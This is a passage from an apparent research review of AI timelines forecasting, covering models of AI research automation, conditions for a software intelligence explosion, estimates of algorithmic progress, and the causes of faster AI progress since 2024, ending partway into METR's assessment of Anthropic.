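Kokotajlo's medians are a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a required uplift of 20, which give a wait of 21 months. Raising the required uplift to 32, the full model's median, adds less than four months. Changing the current uplift has a larger effect. Starting from 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly the lowest plausible figure, makes the wait 44 months.

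A third method extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue, which has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. All three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as some reason for more confidence, but the same few people chose the parameters for all of them. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that these people may have unconsciously leaned toward their existing views, and that Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's results before setting his own uplift parameters.

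### METR's version with eight parameters

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters. METR researcher Thomas Kwa reduced the idea to eight in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). Kwa considered the time horizon too poorly defined to carry so much weight, since the parameter for how quickly doublings get easier could by itself move the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. The simpler model leaves the horizon out:

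dS/dt = (L / (1 − f))^a · C^z · S^(1−β)

f = σ(v · (log(C·S) − log E₅₀))

L is human research labor, C is compute, and f is the share of AI research that AI can do. E₅₀ is the effective compute at which f is one half, and v sets how quickly automation rises from there. The exponents a and z are the returns to labor and compute. People work only on the tasks that AI can't do, so automating half of all research tasks doubles the labor on each remaining task, and automating 99% multiplies it by 100.

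Kwa assumed that AI could do 25% to 50% of the work in January 2026, that algorithmic efficiency was growing fivefold a year and that compute would grow 2.6-fold a year until 2029. In the median simulation, automation passes 99% in 2032. Research output in 2035 is typically 300 to 3,000 times its starting level, even though automation never reaches 100%.

Research output in this model still depends heavily on compute. At the midpoints of Kwa's ranges, a is about 0.2, so a hundredfold increase in labor raises research output only about 2.7-fold. METR notes that compute growth affects research output more than labor growth does, even counting the labor that automation frees up. In the simulations, algorithmic efficiency grows slightly more slowly than an exponential, and AI feedback mostly offsets the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

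A rough calculation gives nearly the same date without any feedback. At the midpoint of Kwa's range for v, going from 37.5% to 99% automation requires about two million times as much effective compute. At the starting growth rate of 13-fold a year (5 × 2.6), that takes 5.7 years, until autumn 2031. The forecast therefore depends less on a runaway loop than on fast growth continuing and on effective compute translating into automation as assumed. This is consistent with Kwa's sensitivity analysis, in which only β and v move the date much, and a date after 2036 requires pessimistic values of both.

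### Two conditions for self-sustaining acceleration

A software-only singularity, also called a software intelligence explosion, requires research to keep accelerating even if compute and human staff stop growing. In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden start from AI that has already automated the research. They estimate that deploying it would at first make algorithmic progress 2 to 32 times as fast as in 2020–2024, with a median of 8.

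Karthik Tadepalli of GovAI, an AI policy research organization, begins his analysis at an earlier stage, when people still do some of the research tasks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* defines "capability" as the share of research tasks AI can do and "efficiency" as AI's output per unit of compute. Improvement on a task AI can already do counts as efficiency.

If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people hold research back. If only capability improves, a fixed stock of chips has to cover more and more tasks, and the AI workforce never grows. An explosion therefore requires both of these returns to exceed one:

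efficiency return = growth of efficiency / growth of research input

capability return = shrinkage of human-only share / ((1 − e) × growth of research input)

All growth rates are yearly and logarithmic. The constant e measures how easily one research task substitutes for another, and Tadepalli takes its value of 0.61 from GATE. An efficiency return above one means that each doubling of cumulative research more than doubles the AI labor available from the same chips. The next doubling requires twice as much research but takes less time, so progress accelerates.

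Tadepalli measures research input by staff growth at leading developers, which is about 2.4-fold a year, or 0.86 in log terms. Efficiency grows an estimated 2.5-fold a year, or 0.92 in log terms. Dividing efficiency growth by staff growth gives an efficiency return of 0.92 / 0.86, or 1.07.

Calculating the capability return requires an estimate of how quickly AI automates the tasks left to humans. Tadepalli combines METR's horizon trend with the spread of task lengths in METR's suite and estimates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining work. Tadepalli then removes the part of horizon growth due to more training compute and gets a capability return of about 3.5. The 60% figure is based on only 15 tasks longer than four hours, and METR did not choose its suite to represent AI research. But even the lowest value in Tadepalli's range, 30%, gives a return of about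 1.4.

Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations, drawing inputs from ranges that span the published estimates. Both conditions held in 49% of them. In another 37% only capability improved fast enough, in 7% only efficiency did, and in 7% neither did. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion, because the input ranges reflect a judgment about weak data.

### Why efficiency decides the result

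The central estimate of the efficiency return is almost exactly at the threshold, so small changes in it determine whether an explosion occurs. The capability return is usually well above one, so errors in it seldom matter. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the variance in whether an explosion occurs, compared with 24% for all five other inputs together. An explosion occurs in none of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth and in 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

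Published estimates of that rate differ by more than a factor of ten. The table shows the four estimates that Tadepalli combines and the efficiency return each would give by itself.

| Measure of efficiency progress | Yearly growth (logarithmic) | Weight | Efficiency return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of a fixed score on science questions, net of cheaper hardware | 1.17 | 1/2 | 1.36 |
| Pretraining compute for fixed language performance | 0.99 | 1/6 | 1.15 |
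| Training improvements that help equally at every scale | 0.09 | 1/6 | 0.10 |
| Compute for fixed image-recognition performance | 0.92 | 1/6 | 1.07 |

The price measure gets half the weight because an explosion depends on how much it costs to run trained AI, and the other three measure training. But the price measure is based on a small set of open models over about a year and a half. Weighting all four measures equally would lower the return to 0.92, below the threshold. Counting experimental compute as a research input, as the upper end of Tadepalli's range does, would lower the original return from 1.07 to 0.80.

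The faster horizon growth that METR reported in November 2026 hardly affects this result, because it raises only the capability return. Experimental compute could be a larger problem. Tadepalli's model leaves it out except in that upper estimate of research input, so a shortage of chips for experiments could stop an explosion even in simulations where both conditions hold. The model also omits superhuman research taste, which would make an explosion more likely, since the AI Futures Model treats taste as the main driver once coding is automated.

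### Too many parameters for the data

The main objection to these models is that a model with enough adjustable parameters can fit almost any historical data. Kwa gives the risk of overfitting as one reason for building the simpler version. The problem is worse for models with AI feedback because AI did little AI research before 2025, so a model with strong feedback and one with none can fit the same history but make different forecasts. Kwa wanted to backtest the eight-parameter model on data from before 2026 but concluded that this was probably not feasible, since the effect it describes had barely begun.

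The AI Futures Project replies that a few of its model's parameters matter far more than the others. Its website gives the five most influential ones their own sliders and lets users switch off some features. Kokotajlo and Lifland admit that many of their values are intuitive guesses, but they argue that forecasters without a model make similar guesses without stating them, whereas an explicit model lets critics find and change the numbers they disagree with. This reply addresses the complaint about complexity better than the one about evidence, because the most influential parameters, such as the change in difficulty from one doubling to the next, are also among the hardest to measure.

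Kwa's simpler model, which has eight parameters, also forecasts near-complete automation in the early 2030s. METR concludes from this that the AI Futures Model's results are fairly robust to simplification. However, Kwa took the parameter values partly from other timelines models, which makes the agreement weaker evidence.

Some critics prefer to extrapolate the existing trend. One commenter on the AI Futures Model argued that a forecaster who adjusted Moore's law for investment in 1990 would have done worse than one who just extended the trend, and shared a chart in which chip progress tracked time slightly more closely than it tracked cumulative investment. The commenter still expected the trend to break if investment stopped or if AI greatly accelerated research. Kokotajlo asked why a moderate change in investment wouldn't also affect the trend, if a large one would break it.

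The people who build these models also choose most of the inputs, so outside scrutiny could help. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the think tank RAND, calls for independent institutions to test the models' core assumptions and compare their predictions with what happens.

Repeated measurements of AI's share of research would allow such a test. Suppose AI could do 20% of the work at the start of 2025 and 37.5% a year later. If automation kept following Kwa's S-curve at the same pace, it would reach 99% almost six years after that. A few more yearly measurements would show whether automation was keeping to that pace, slowing down or speeding up.

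## Whether algorithmic progress follows the calendar or compute

Most compute-based forecasts still depend on the date. The forecaster projects training compute from spending plans, then multiplies it by an algorithmic efficiency that grows by a fixed factor every year. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), for example, combines better chips, larger investment and better algorithms into roughly tenfold yearly growth in effective compute. Training compute accounts for about a factor of four, which leaves about 2.5 for algorithms. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives similar yearly figures of fivefold growth in compute for the largest training runs and two- to sixfold growth in efficiency. If developers stopped adding compute, this kind of forecast would still show effective compute growing each year by the algorithmic factor.

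Treating algorithmic progress as a function of time is reasonable if researchers find better methods at a steady pace whatever happens to compute. It is wrong if they need ever more compute for their experiments, as Whitfill and colleagues assume, or if the methods save more compute in larger training runs. In either case, slower growth in compute also slows algorithmic progress.

### Where the threefold figure comes from

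The usual fixed factor is about three a year. It comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), in which Anson Ho and colleagues analyzed 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, they found that developers needed only half as much pretraining compute to match an earlier result after about 8.4 months, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3. That is a 2.7-fold gain a year, with a range of 1.8 to 6.3, and a gain of about 22,000-fold over the whole period.

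Nobody observed this gain directly. The study related each model's prediction error to its size, its amount of training text and its release date, and credited the date with whatever size and text could not explain. Economists measure productivity growth in the same way, as the part of economic growth left over after they count labor and capital, a parallel that *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) draws. In simplified form, the assumption is

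log(effective compute) = log C + g · t

where C is training compute, t is the date and g is the rate of algorithmic progress. The rate g is the same for every developer and at every scale of training.

Ho has since called the first part of that assumption clearly false, because some developers have better methods and data than others. *The Least Understood Driver of AI Progress*, Ho's February 2026 article for Epoch AI, describes an objection by Parker Whitfill that these differences could bias the estimate in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower. The article also gives a wider interval for the threefold figure, 1.5 to 64, calculated from updated data. Compute also rose over time in the sample, which makes the effects of compute and date hard to separate.

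### What the later estimates measure

Later estimates of algorithmic progress run as high as sixtyfold a year. *The Closing Window* (2026), which examines how governments could restrain advanced AI, uses a range of threefold to sixtyfold. At the low end, the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold in about two years. At the high end, the same drop takes less than seven months, so a legal limit on training compute would soon be out of date. The estimates differ in large part because they hold different things fixed.

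The 2024 study covered only pretraining and measured models by their prediction error. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the 2025 paper behind the ECI, used benchmark performance, which also reflects post-training stages such as reinforcement learning. Its main method estimated a sixfold gain a year, with intervals for different model families ranging from 2 to 50. Another regression on the same data gave a 20-fold gain, and a direct comparison of models with similar scores gave about a tenfold gain.

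Counting post-training tends to raise the estimate of algorithmic progress. Developers rarely publish how much compute they use for it, so its benefits show up in benchmark scores while much of that compute is missing from the reported totals. Epoch AI has estimated that the move to reasoning models improved scores on some benchmarks about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute would have, though those models also cost more to run.

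Whitfill and colleagues estimated the yearly gain in efficiency at a fixed METR time horizon. They divided the horizon's growth rate by its elasticity, γ, to get the growth rate of effective compute, then subtracted the growth rate of training compute. They found a gain of 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% interval from about 2 to 37. The estimate is sensitive to small errors in γ. If the horizon doubles every seven months and training compute grows fourfold a year, their γ of 0.454 implies a 3.4-fold yearly gain. A γ of 0.35 would imply 7.4-fold, and a γ of 0.6 would imply 1.8-fold.

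The highest estimates are for catch-up progress, the fall in the least compute any model has used to reach a given score. In December 2025, Aaron Scher plotted this minimum over time for a range of scores. The median decline was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average gave about 60-fold. One score level gave about 30,000-fold, which shows how unstable a trend fitted to a few models can be. Scher judged the overall rate to be 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

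| Estimate | What it holds fixed | Yearly gain | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Prediction error after pretraining | 3 | 1.5 to 64 |
| Whitfill and colleagues | METR's time horizon | 3.5 | 2 to 37 |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Epoch Capabilities Index | 6 | 2 to 50 |
| Scher (2025) | Benchmark score, cheapest model only | 16 to 60 | 2 to 200 |

Catching up is easier than leading because a follower knows the goal is achievable and can train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, a technique called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities and took 3% of the teacher's training compute. Compute figures for distilled models usually leave out the compute used to train the teacher. Distillation also can't take a developer past the larger model's capability. The 16-fold and 60-fold figures are therefore relevant to how fast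 capabilities spread, but multiplying the leading developers' compute by them will overestimate how capable the best models will be.

### Software and compute at the frontier

A single dataset clearly shows the difference between the best models and the cheapest ones. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analyzed 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It explained each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, by training compute, release period and developer, and treated the rest as specific to the model.

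The best model in the first period was Meta's Llama 2 70B, and the best in the last was OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The log-odds of a correct answer rose by 2.5 between them. More compute added 2.9, which is more than the whole improvement. Progress shared across the field added 0.7 and the developers' own methods added 0.3, while GPT-4.5's poor efficiency for an OpenAI model subtracted 1.3. Among major developers, however, the minimum compute needed to score 15% fell 50-fold, entirely because of better methods.

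Shared progress over the three periods was equivalent to a 7.5-fold increase in compute, or roughly 3.5-fold a year. But in the regression, all of it came between the first and second periods. A fixed yearly rate would have produced a steadier rise, although with only three periods the pattern could be noise.

The compute figures are a weak point in the frontier result. For the large closed models, Mertens and colleagues used an outside website's estimates, which put GPT-4.5 at about 4 × 10^27 FLOP. Compute remained the main driver when they left those models out. Their study excluded reasoning models, so the result describes a period when developers improved their best models mainly by making them larger.

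### The search for the missing innovations

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the causes of the 22,000-fold gain using ablations, experiments that replace one part of a model with an older version and measure how much more compute the model then needs. Their test model was a small Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, with 3.6 million parameters.

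Most of the gains were small. A newer activation function made training 1.17 times as efficient, and a newer way of encoding word positions made it 1.44 times as efficient. The gain was 1.87 times from changing where the network normalizes its signals and 1.67 times from replacing an older optimizer with AdamW. Changing the learning rate schedule made almost no difference.

The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains, including the one from replacing LSTMs, the leading language models before Transformers, predicts a 21.7-fold improvement, but the modern Transformer was only 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The old engine does worse there than in the car it was built for, so the test exaggerates the value of the new one.

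Published estimates for three innovations that the experiments did not test add a factor of about 2 for mixture-of-experts models (which use only part of the network for each token), 3 for better data, and 1.6 for better tokenizers. This brings the total to about 76, still short of 22,000 by a factor of 290.

Their proposed explanation is that the gap between LSTMs and Transformers grows with scale. The 7.9-fold advantage applies at a fairly high prediction error, which even the weakest models could reach. At a lower error, which takes more compute to reach, the advantage was 29-fold. After they subtracted the error that no model can remove, the remaining error fell with compute C in proportion to C^(−0.067) for the LSTM and C^(−0.093) for the Transformer. Reverting four later improvements to the Transformer changed its exponent only slightly, to −0.089.

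A second change also matters more at large scales. Developers following a 2020 scaling law put most of their extra compute into larger models. In 2022, the Chinchilla study showed that they should increase model size and training text in equal proportion. The older rule wastes little compute in small training runs but more as runs get larger.

Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated both effects to about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a leading training run in 2023. At that scale, the switch from LSTMs to Transformers contributes a factor of 352, the Chinchilla correction 3.7 and everything else 2.6, for a total of about 3,360. The two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale. The total still falls short of 22,000 by a factor of 6.5, and data, omitted innovations or errors in the exponents could explain the gap.

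### Efficiency gains without a new method

Suppose an old and a new method have the same error at some starting level of compute, and their errors then fall with the two exponents above. A developer adopts the new method in year 0, never improves it, and quadruples its training compute every year. To match the new method at r times the starting compute, the old one would need r^(0.093/0.067), or r^1.388, times the starting compute. The measured efficiency gain is the ratio of the two amounts, r^0.388.

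| Year | Compute used | Compute the old method would need | Measured efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 16 | 47 | 2.9 |
| 4 | 256 | 2,200 | 8.6 |
| 6 | 4,096 | 103,000 | 25 |

Efficiency seems to improve by 71% a year, even though nobody has invented a new algorithm since year 0. If the developer stopped adding compute in year 4, the gain would stay at a factor of 8.6. If compute doubled each year instead of quadrupling, apparent progress would fall to 31% a year. A forecaster who fitted a fixed yearly factor to the first six years would predict neither the halt nor the slowdown.

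The apparent progress also depends on the reference method. The gain is zero in every year if the reference is the new method itself. Gundlach and colleagues make the same point with mixture-of-experts Transformers, whose efficiency relative to an LSTM grows by about 63% a year as compute rises, while their advantage over an ordinary Transformer stays at a factor of two.

This creates a risk of double counting. In the example, the developer's error after six years is lower by a factor of 4,096^0.093, or 2.2. A forecaster who applies the new method's exponent to the table's effective compute of 103,000 instead gets a factor of 2.9. The new method's exponent already includes the benefit of scale, so a forecaster who measures effective compute against the old method must also use the old method's exponent.

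For the same reason, the findings of Gundlach and colleagues can explain at most part of the recent progress. METR's trend starts with GPT-2, which was already a Transformer, and Whitfill and colleagues measured γ on modern Transformers. The switch from LSTMs therefore can't account for the 3.5-fold yearly gain they estimated. The Chinchilla correction could explain part of that gain, and the rest must come from data, post-training, other methods or errors in the estimate.

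### Small models and long extrapolations

The 3,360-fold figure is extrapolated across more than four orders of magnitude of compute from models with fewer than 30 million parameters. It is very sensitive to the difference between the exponents. When Gundlach and colleagues changed that difference by 25% in either direction, keeping the measured results at 10^16 FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The share due to the two scale-dependent changes was less sensitive and remained above half.

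The LSTM may also be a weak baseline. Researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers and published little on scaling LSTMs, so better LSTM settings could narrow the gap. The experiments did not vary the training data either.

Ho accepts that scale dependence probably explains much of the measured progress but calls the extrapolation heroic. Ho adds that capabilities improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale. Ho still estimates that algorithmic progress, including post-training, is about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50.

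Steve Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, goes further and calls the threefold figure mostly an artifact of its method. Byrnes estimates that, apart from the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, improvements to the learning algorithm have added less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year. A commenter objected that the paper by Gundlach and colleagues tested only six innovations. The commenter listed 15 others from recent Chinese models, including the Muon optimizer, which may be worth a factor of two alone. One of the paper's authors replied that it was meant to explain progress only up to 2023. That is fair, but it means the paper can't show how fast methods have improved since then.

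Some omitted innovations could strengthen the case for scale dependence. Gundlach and colleagues treat mixture-of-experts models as a constant twofold gain. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies in which the gain grows with compute. One estimates a 7-fold gain at 10^22 FLOP, and the other a 20-fold gain at 10^20 FLOP. Forethought also suspects that reinforcement learning works better in larger models, because a model has to succeed sometimes before training can reinforce its successes, but it found no clean measurement of this effect.

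Recent models, however, provide evidence against strong scale dependence. If new methods had been strongly scale-dependent, each tenfold increase in compute should have helped later models more than earlier ones. Mertens and colleagues found no statistically significant change of this kind between 2022 and 2025. The large scale-dependent changes may have come before 2022.

### How much comes from better data

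Better training data can also reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability, and the usual estimates count this reduction as algorithmic progress. Beren Millidge (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that better data accounts for most of that progress. Developers have moved from raw web pages to heavily filtered and often synthetic text aimed at the tasks they want models to do.

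In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) tested this by training models from scratch. They took a public training recipe and a public text collection from each of several years between 2019 and 2025, trained models on the combinations with up to 10^19 FLOP, and compared them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Switching from the 2019 data to the 2025 data improved results as much as using 12 times the compute. Switching from GPT-2's recipe to that of OLMo 2, a 2025 open model, improved them as much as using 3.7 times the compute.

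The two changes together gave a 1.57-fold gain a year, or about 15-fold over six years. Multiplied together, the separate gains would come to 44-fold, so the improvements overlap here too. All the recipes were for Transformers and the compute budgets were the same for every year, so this is the most direct evidence that efficiency improves with the date when compute is fixed. On a logarithmic scale, the rate is about two-fifths of the usual threefold a year.

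Byrnes reaches a similar rate from a single case. In 2019, OpenAI spent about $43,000 training GPT-2. Seven years later, nanochat, a small open project, spent $73 to train a model that matched GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks, about 600 times less. Byrnes attributes a factor of six to cheaper hardware, which leaves a 100-fold improvement from software and data, or about 1.9-fold a year.

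These rates may not apply at the frontier. Patel and Han note that some of the methods they tested are designed to keep very large training runs stable, a benefit that small runs can't show. The gains from better data could also shrink with scale, because poor text takes up a small model's limited capacity, while a large model has room for almost everything. Forethought cites a study in which filtering data helped at small scales but did harm with enough compute. In that case, unlike improvements that grow with scale, better data would be most useful to developers whose compute has stopped growing.

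### If compute growth slows

Suppose training compute has been growing fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, so that effective compute grows twelvefold. The table shows how fast effective compute would grow after a slowdown if efficiency followed the calendar, compute or an equal mixture of the two.

| What efficiency follows | Compute still grows fourfold | Compute grows twofold | Compute stops growing |
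|---|---|---|---|
| The calendar | 12 | 6 | 3 |
| Half calendar, half compute | 12 | 4.6 | 1.7 |
| Compute | 12 | 3.5 | 1 |

If compute doubles every year, a thousandfold increase in effective compute would take 3.9 years if efficiency followed the calendar and 5.6 years if it followed compute. The difference is much larger if compute stops growing, because effective compute would then triple every year in the first case and not grow at all in the second.

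The mixed row is closest to the evidence from pretraining. Using figures from an earlier version of the paper by Gundlach and colleagues, Forethought calculates that efficiency doubled about every 7 months as compute grew historically, but would have doubled only every 13 months if compute had stayed at 10^18 FLOP. Even that slower rate comes almost entirely from the switch to Transformers. Patel and Han's rate, which excludes that switch, implies a doubling time of about 18 months. None of these figures includes the reinforcement learning behind many recent gains.

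The bottom row covers two mechanisms that differ in how quickly progress would stop. In the model of Whitfill and colleagues, researchers need compute to discover new methods, so progress fades gradually once experimental compute stops growing. With scale-dependent methods, developers need compute to benefit from what they already know, so the gains stop as soon as training runs stop growing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes an extreme case that amounts to

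capability = T × min(A, T)

where T is training compute and A is the quality of the algorithms. Once A exceeds T, better algorithms add nothing until developers train with more compute.

The mechanism matters for forecasts in which AI takes over AI research. These forecasts usually include research effort and sometimes experimental compute, but not the scale of training runs. If many automated researchers found methods that only help in larger runs, those methods would be of little use on a fixed stock of chips. Ho therefore considers a software intelligence explosion less likely, but doesn't rule it out, because automated researchers might find methods that work well at any scale or build better training data.

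Scale dependence could also make progress after a halt faster than the past suggests. Forethought argues that larger training runs make new kinds of methods worth finding, some of which would look useless in small experiments. If developers stopped scaling at 10^32 FLOP instead of 10^27, researchers might have many such methods left to discover. Measurements at 10^18 FLOP are weak evidence of how many.

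## What explains the faster progress since 2024

Measured AI progress roughly doubled in speed around 2024. On Epoch AI's index, the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 points a year afterward. At five points per doubling of the time horizon, horizons grew threefold a year before the change and eightfold a year after it. Forecasters have estimated a similar change from METR's chart, from threefold to tenfold a year.

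Growth in training compute does not seem to have sped up to match. If horizons grew in strict proportion to compute, an increase from threefold to tenfold horizon growth would have required compute growth to rise from about 3.3-fold to about 12-fold a year. But Anson Ho observed in February 2026 that capabilities had improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute. METR, which saw Anthropic's internal figures, later ruled out faster compute growth as the cause of a speed-up at the company.

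The period is therefore the closest thing forecasters have to a natural experiment, since one input kept growing at its old rate while progress sped up. It is messy because developers also changed their training methods and let models use more compute on each answer, and AI began to help with the research.

### One change of pace or continuing acceleration

Epoch AI tested eight kinds of curve by fitting each to earlier models and predicting the results of later ones, mainly over the next six months. On the ECI, METR's horizon and a mathematics index, the best predictions came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models, which reason in writing before they answer, and one for all other models. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several curves that accelerate continuously did nearly as well, so the test could not show whether progress had sped up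 once or was still speeding up.

Newer scores look more like a single change in the rate of progress. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen linearly by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. The record rose 13.4 points in the 11 months from o1-mini to GPT-5 and 12.5 points in the 10 months from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5, or about 15 points a year in both periods.

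The size and date of the change are less certain. Epoch AI estimated a 90% acceleration in the ECI, beginning in April 2024, but only a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizon, beginning that October. The April date is five months before the first reasoning model. Reasoning models could still be the cause, because a fitted line that can change slope but not jump will start to steepen before a sudden rise.

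### Reinforcement learning from a small base

Developers make reasoning models by applying large amounts of RL to a pretrained model. DeepSeek provides a fairly clean comparison because it built its reasoning model R1 on the same pretrained model as V3. Epoch AI's index puts V3, released in December 2024, at 133.1 and R1, released 25 days later, at 139.7. The 6.6-point gain is about a year's progress at the pace of models without reasoning. None of it came from a larger pretraining run, though it includes the effect of R1's longer answers.

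A switch to reinforcement learning (RL) explains a one-time jump in scores, but it explains a lasting increase in the rate of progress only if developers keep increasing RL compute much faster than total compute. They can do that only while RL is a small part of the total. Toby Ord estimated in October 2025 that developers had already increased RL training about a million-fold while at most doubling the total cost of training. By his estimate, another million-fold increase would make the total cost about a million times larger.

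Suppose a developer spends 0.1% of its training compute on RL, and each year it increases RL compute 100-fold and total compute fourfold. RL's share rises to 2.5% after one year and 63% after two. From then on, RL compute can't grow much faster than total compute. If each tenfold increase in RL compute adds 4 points to the ECI and everything else adds 7 points a year, the ECI rises 15 points a year during the scale-up. Once RL compute grows only fourfold a year, it adds 2.4 points a year, and the ECI's annual gain falls to 9.4 points.

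One objection to this explanation is that progress should have slowed by now. Forecasters who favored it expected a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, but the ECI kept rising at the same pace through June 2026, and METR's time horizon was still growing tenfold a year in November.

Better pretraining may help explain the faster progress. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that developers should compare their models on pretraining loss (the prediction error of the base model), because he regards most other techniques as ways of harnessing what pretraining produces. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that OpenAI's loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

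overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics. OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities between 0.68 and 0.70. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

OpenAI's loss was falling slowly throughout 2024 and 2025, when the ECI had already sped up, so better pretraining can't explain the original speedup. That strengthens the case for RL and longer reasoning in those two years. The 2026 data, however, point to pretraining. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes them as confirmation that pretraining still has room to improve, which a forecaster who credits all recent gains to RL would miss.

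If gains from RL are fading while gains from pretraining grow, total progress could look like a straight line, which would explain why the capability indices show no acceleration in 2026. This remains a guess because the loss figures come from one developer and one set of held-out code.

### How much came from larger inference budgets

Reasoning models also use far more tokens per answer. Epoch AI says it cannot cleanly separate the effect of this from that of RL, because both changes arrived within a few months of each other. Alibaba's two July 2025 versions of its largest Qwen3 model give some idea of the combined effect. The version that reasons at length scored 144.8 on the ECI, and the one that answers directly scored 139.0.

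If larger budgets were the main cause of faster progress, part of the trend would reflect growth in users' spending, and the trend would slow when that spending stopped growing. In AISI's cyber tests, horizons had an elasticity of 0.65 with respect to tokens. At that elasticity, tokens per task would have to grow an extra 6.4-fold every year for budgets alone to raise horizon growth from threefold to tenfold a year. This extra growth would compound to about a hundredfold over two and a half years.

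Ord has argued that inference accounts for much of the recent improvement. A researcher on the AI Futures Model disagreed and tested the idea on GPT-4 and GPT-5. The AI Futures Model's estimate is that GPT-5 had 10,000 times more effective compute than GPT-4. On the researcher's reading of Ord's exchange rates between training and inference compute, the same gain would take 100 times as much inference compute if the increase had all come from RL, or a million times as much if it had all come from pretraining.

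In METR's results, the inference spending GPT-4o needed to match GPT-5 seemed to depend on the length of the task. METR's chart of performance against tokens did not include GPT-4, but the later GPT-4o leveled off at a time horizon of about 10 minutes, while GPT-5 passed two hours. On 10-minute tasks, GPT-5 was slightly more expensive than GPT-4o, although the chart probably overstated GPT-5's cost. On two-hour tasks, GPT-4o could not have matched GPT-5 on any practical budget.

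Combining these results with Ord's cost figures for GPT-5 gives a rough split. The table assumes that GPT-4o's horizon stays at its plateau at both budgets.

| Model | Horizon at $10 per task | Horizon at $240 per task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 45 minutes | 2 hours |

The total gain is 12-fold. A user who first switches to GPT-5 at $10 and then raises the budget gets a 4.5-fold gain from the model and a 2.7-fold gain from spending. On a logarithmic scale, the model accounts for about 60% of the total and spending for 40%. A user who raises the budget first gains nothing until they switch models, so the model accounts for the entire gain. Neither order is more correct, because GPT-5's main advantage is that it can use a budget that would be wasted on GPT-4o.

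METR tests models at budgets beyond this plateau, so its trend mostly reflects the plateau's rise. Larger test budgets can't explain much of that rise, but training can, including RL that teaches models to keep working productively for longer.

Better models can reduce spending. The same AI Futures researcher noted that Claude Opus 4.5, released two months after Claude Sonnet 4.5, matched Sonnet's high scores on SWE-bench Verified with about a fifth of the tokens. Opus cost 1 to 1.7 times as much per token, so the same result cost roughly a third to a fifth as much. The researcher concluded that a large majority of the gains that matter had not come from inference, but would forecast slower progress if they had.

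According to overfeed.news, OpenAI says that written reasoning does not reduce a model's loss. Longer reasoning therefore cannot explain the faster fall in loss since February 2026, though it could still explain the 2024 speed-up in benchmark scores.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

AI assistance is unlikely to have caused the faster progress in 2024, when AI systems were poor research assistants. In METR's trial in early 2025, AI tools made experienced open-source developers 19% slower. When METR (2026) repeated the experiment with late-2025 tools, tasks took an estimated 18% less time for returning developers and 4% less for new recruits, though both confidence intervals included no effect. METR thinks the true benefit of these later tools could be much larger, because the developers and tasks that gained most from AI tended to drop out of the experiment.

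AI's contribution to AI research could cause a later speed-up. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR examined whether AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what it saw, which includes internal data on pretraining, RL and training compute, benchmark scores for unreleased models, and forecasts for a future model. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also interviewed about 15 employees. METR did not try the unreleased models or ask to.

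Most of the METR team concluded that, on well-specified tasks, Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) gives the fullest account of the figures behind this conclusion. The main figure comes from AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI.

| Basis of the estimate | Speed relative to earlier pace |
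|---|---|
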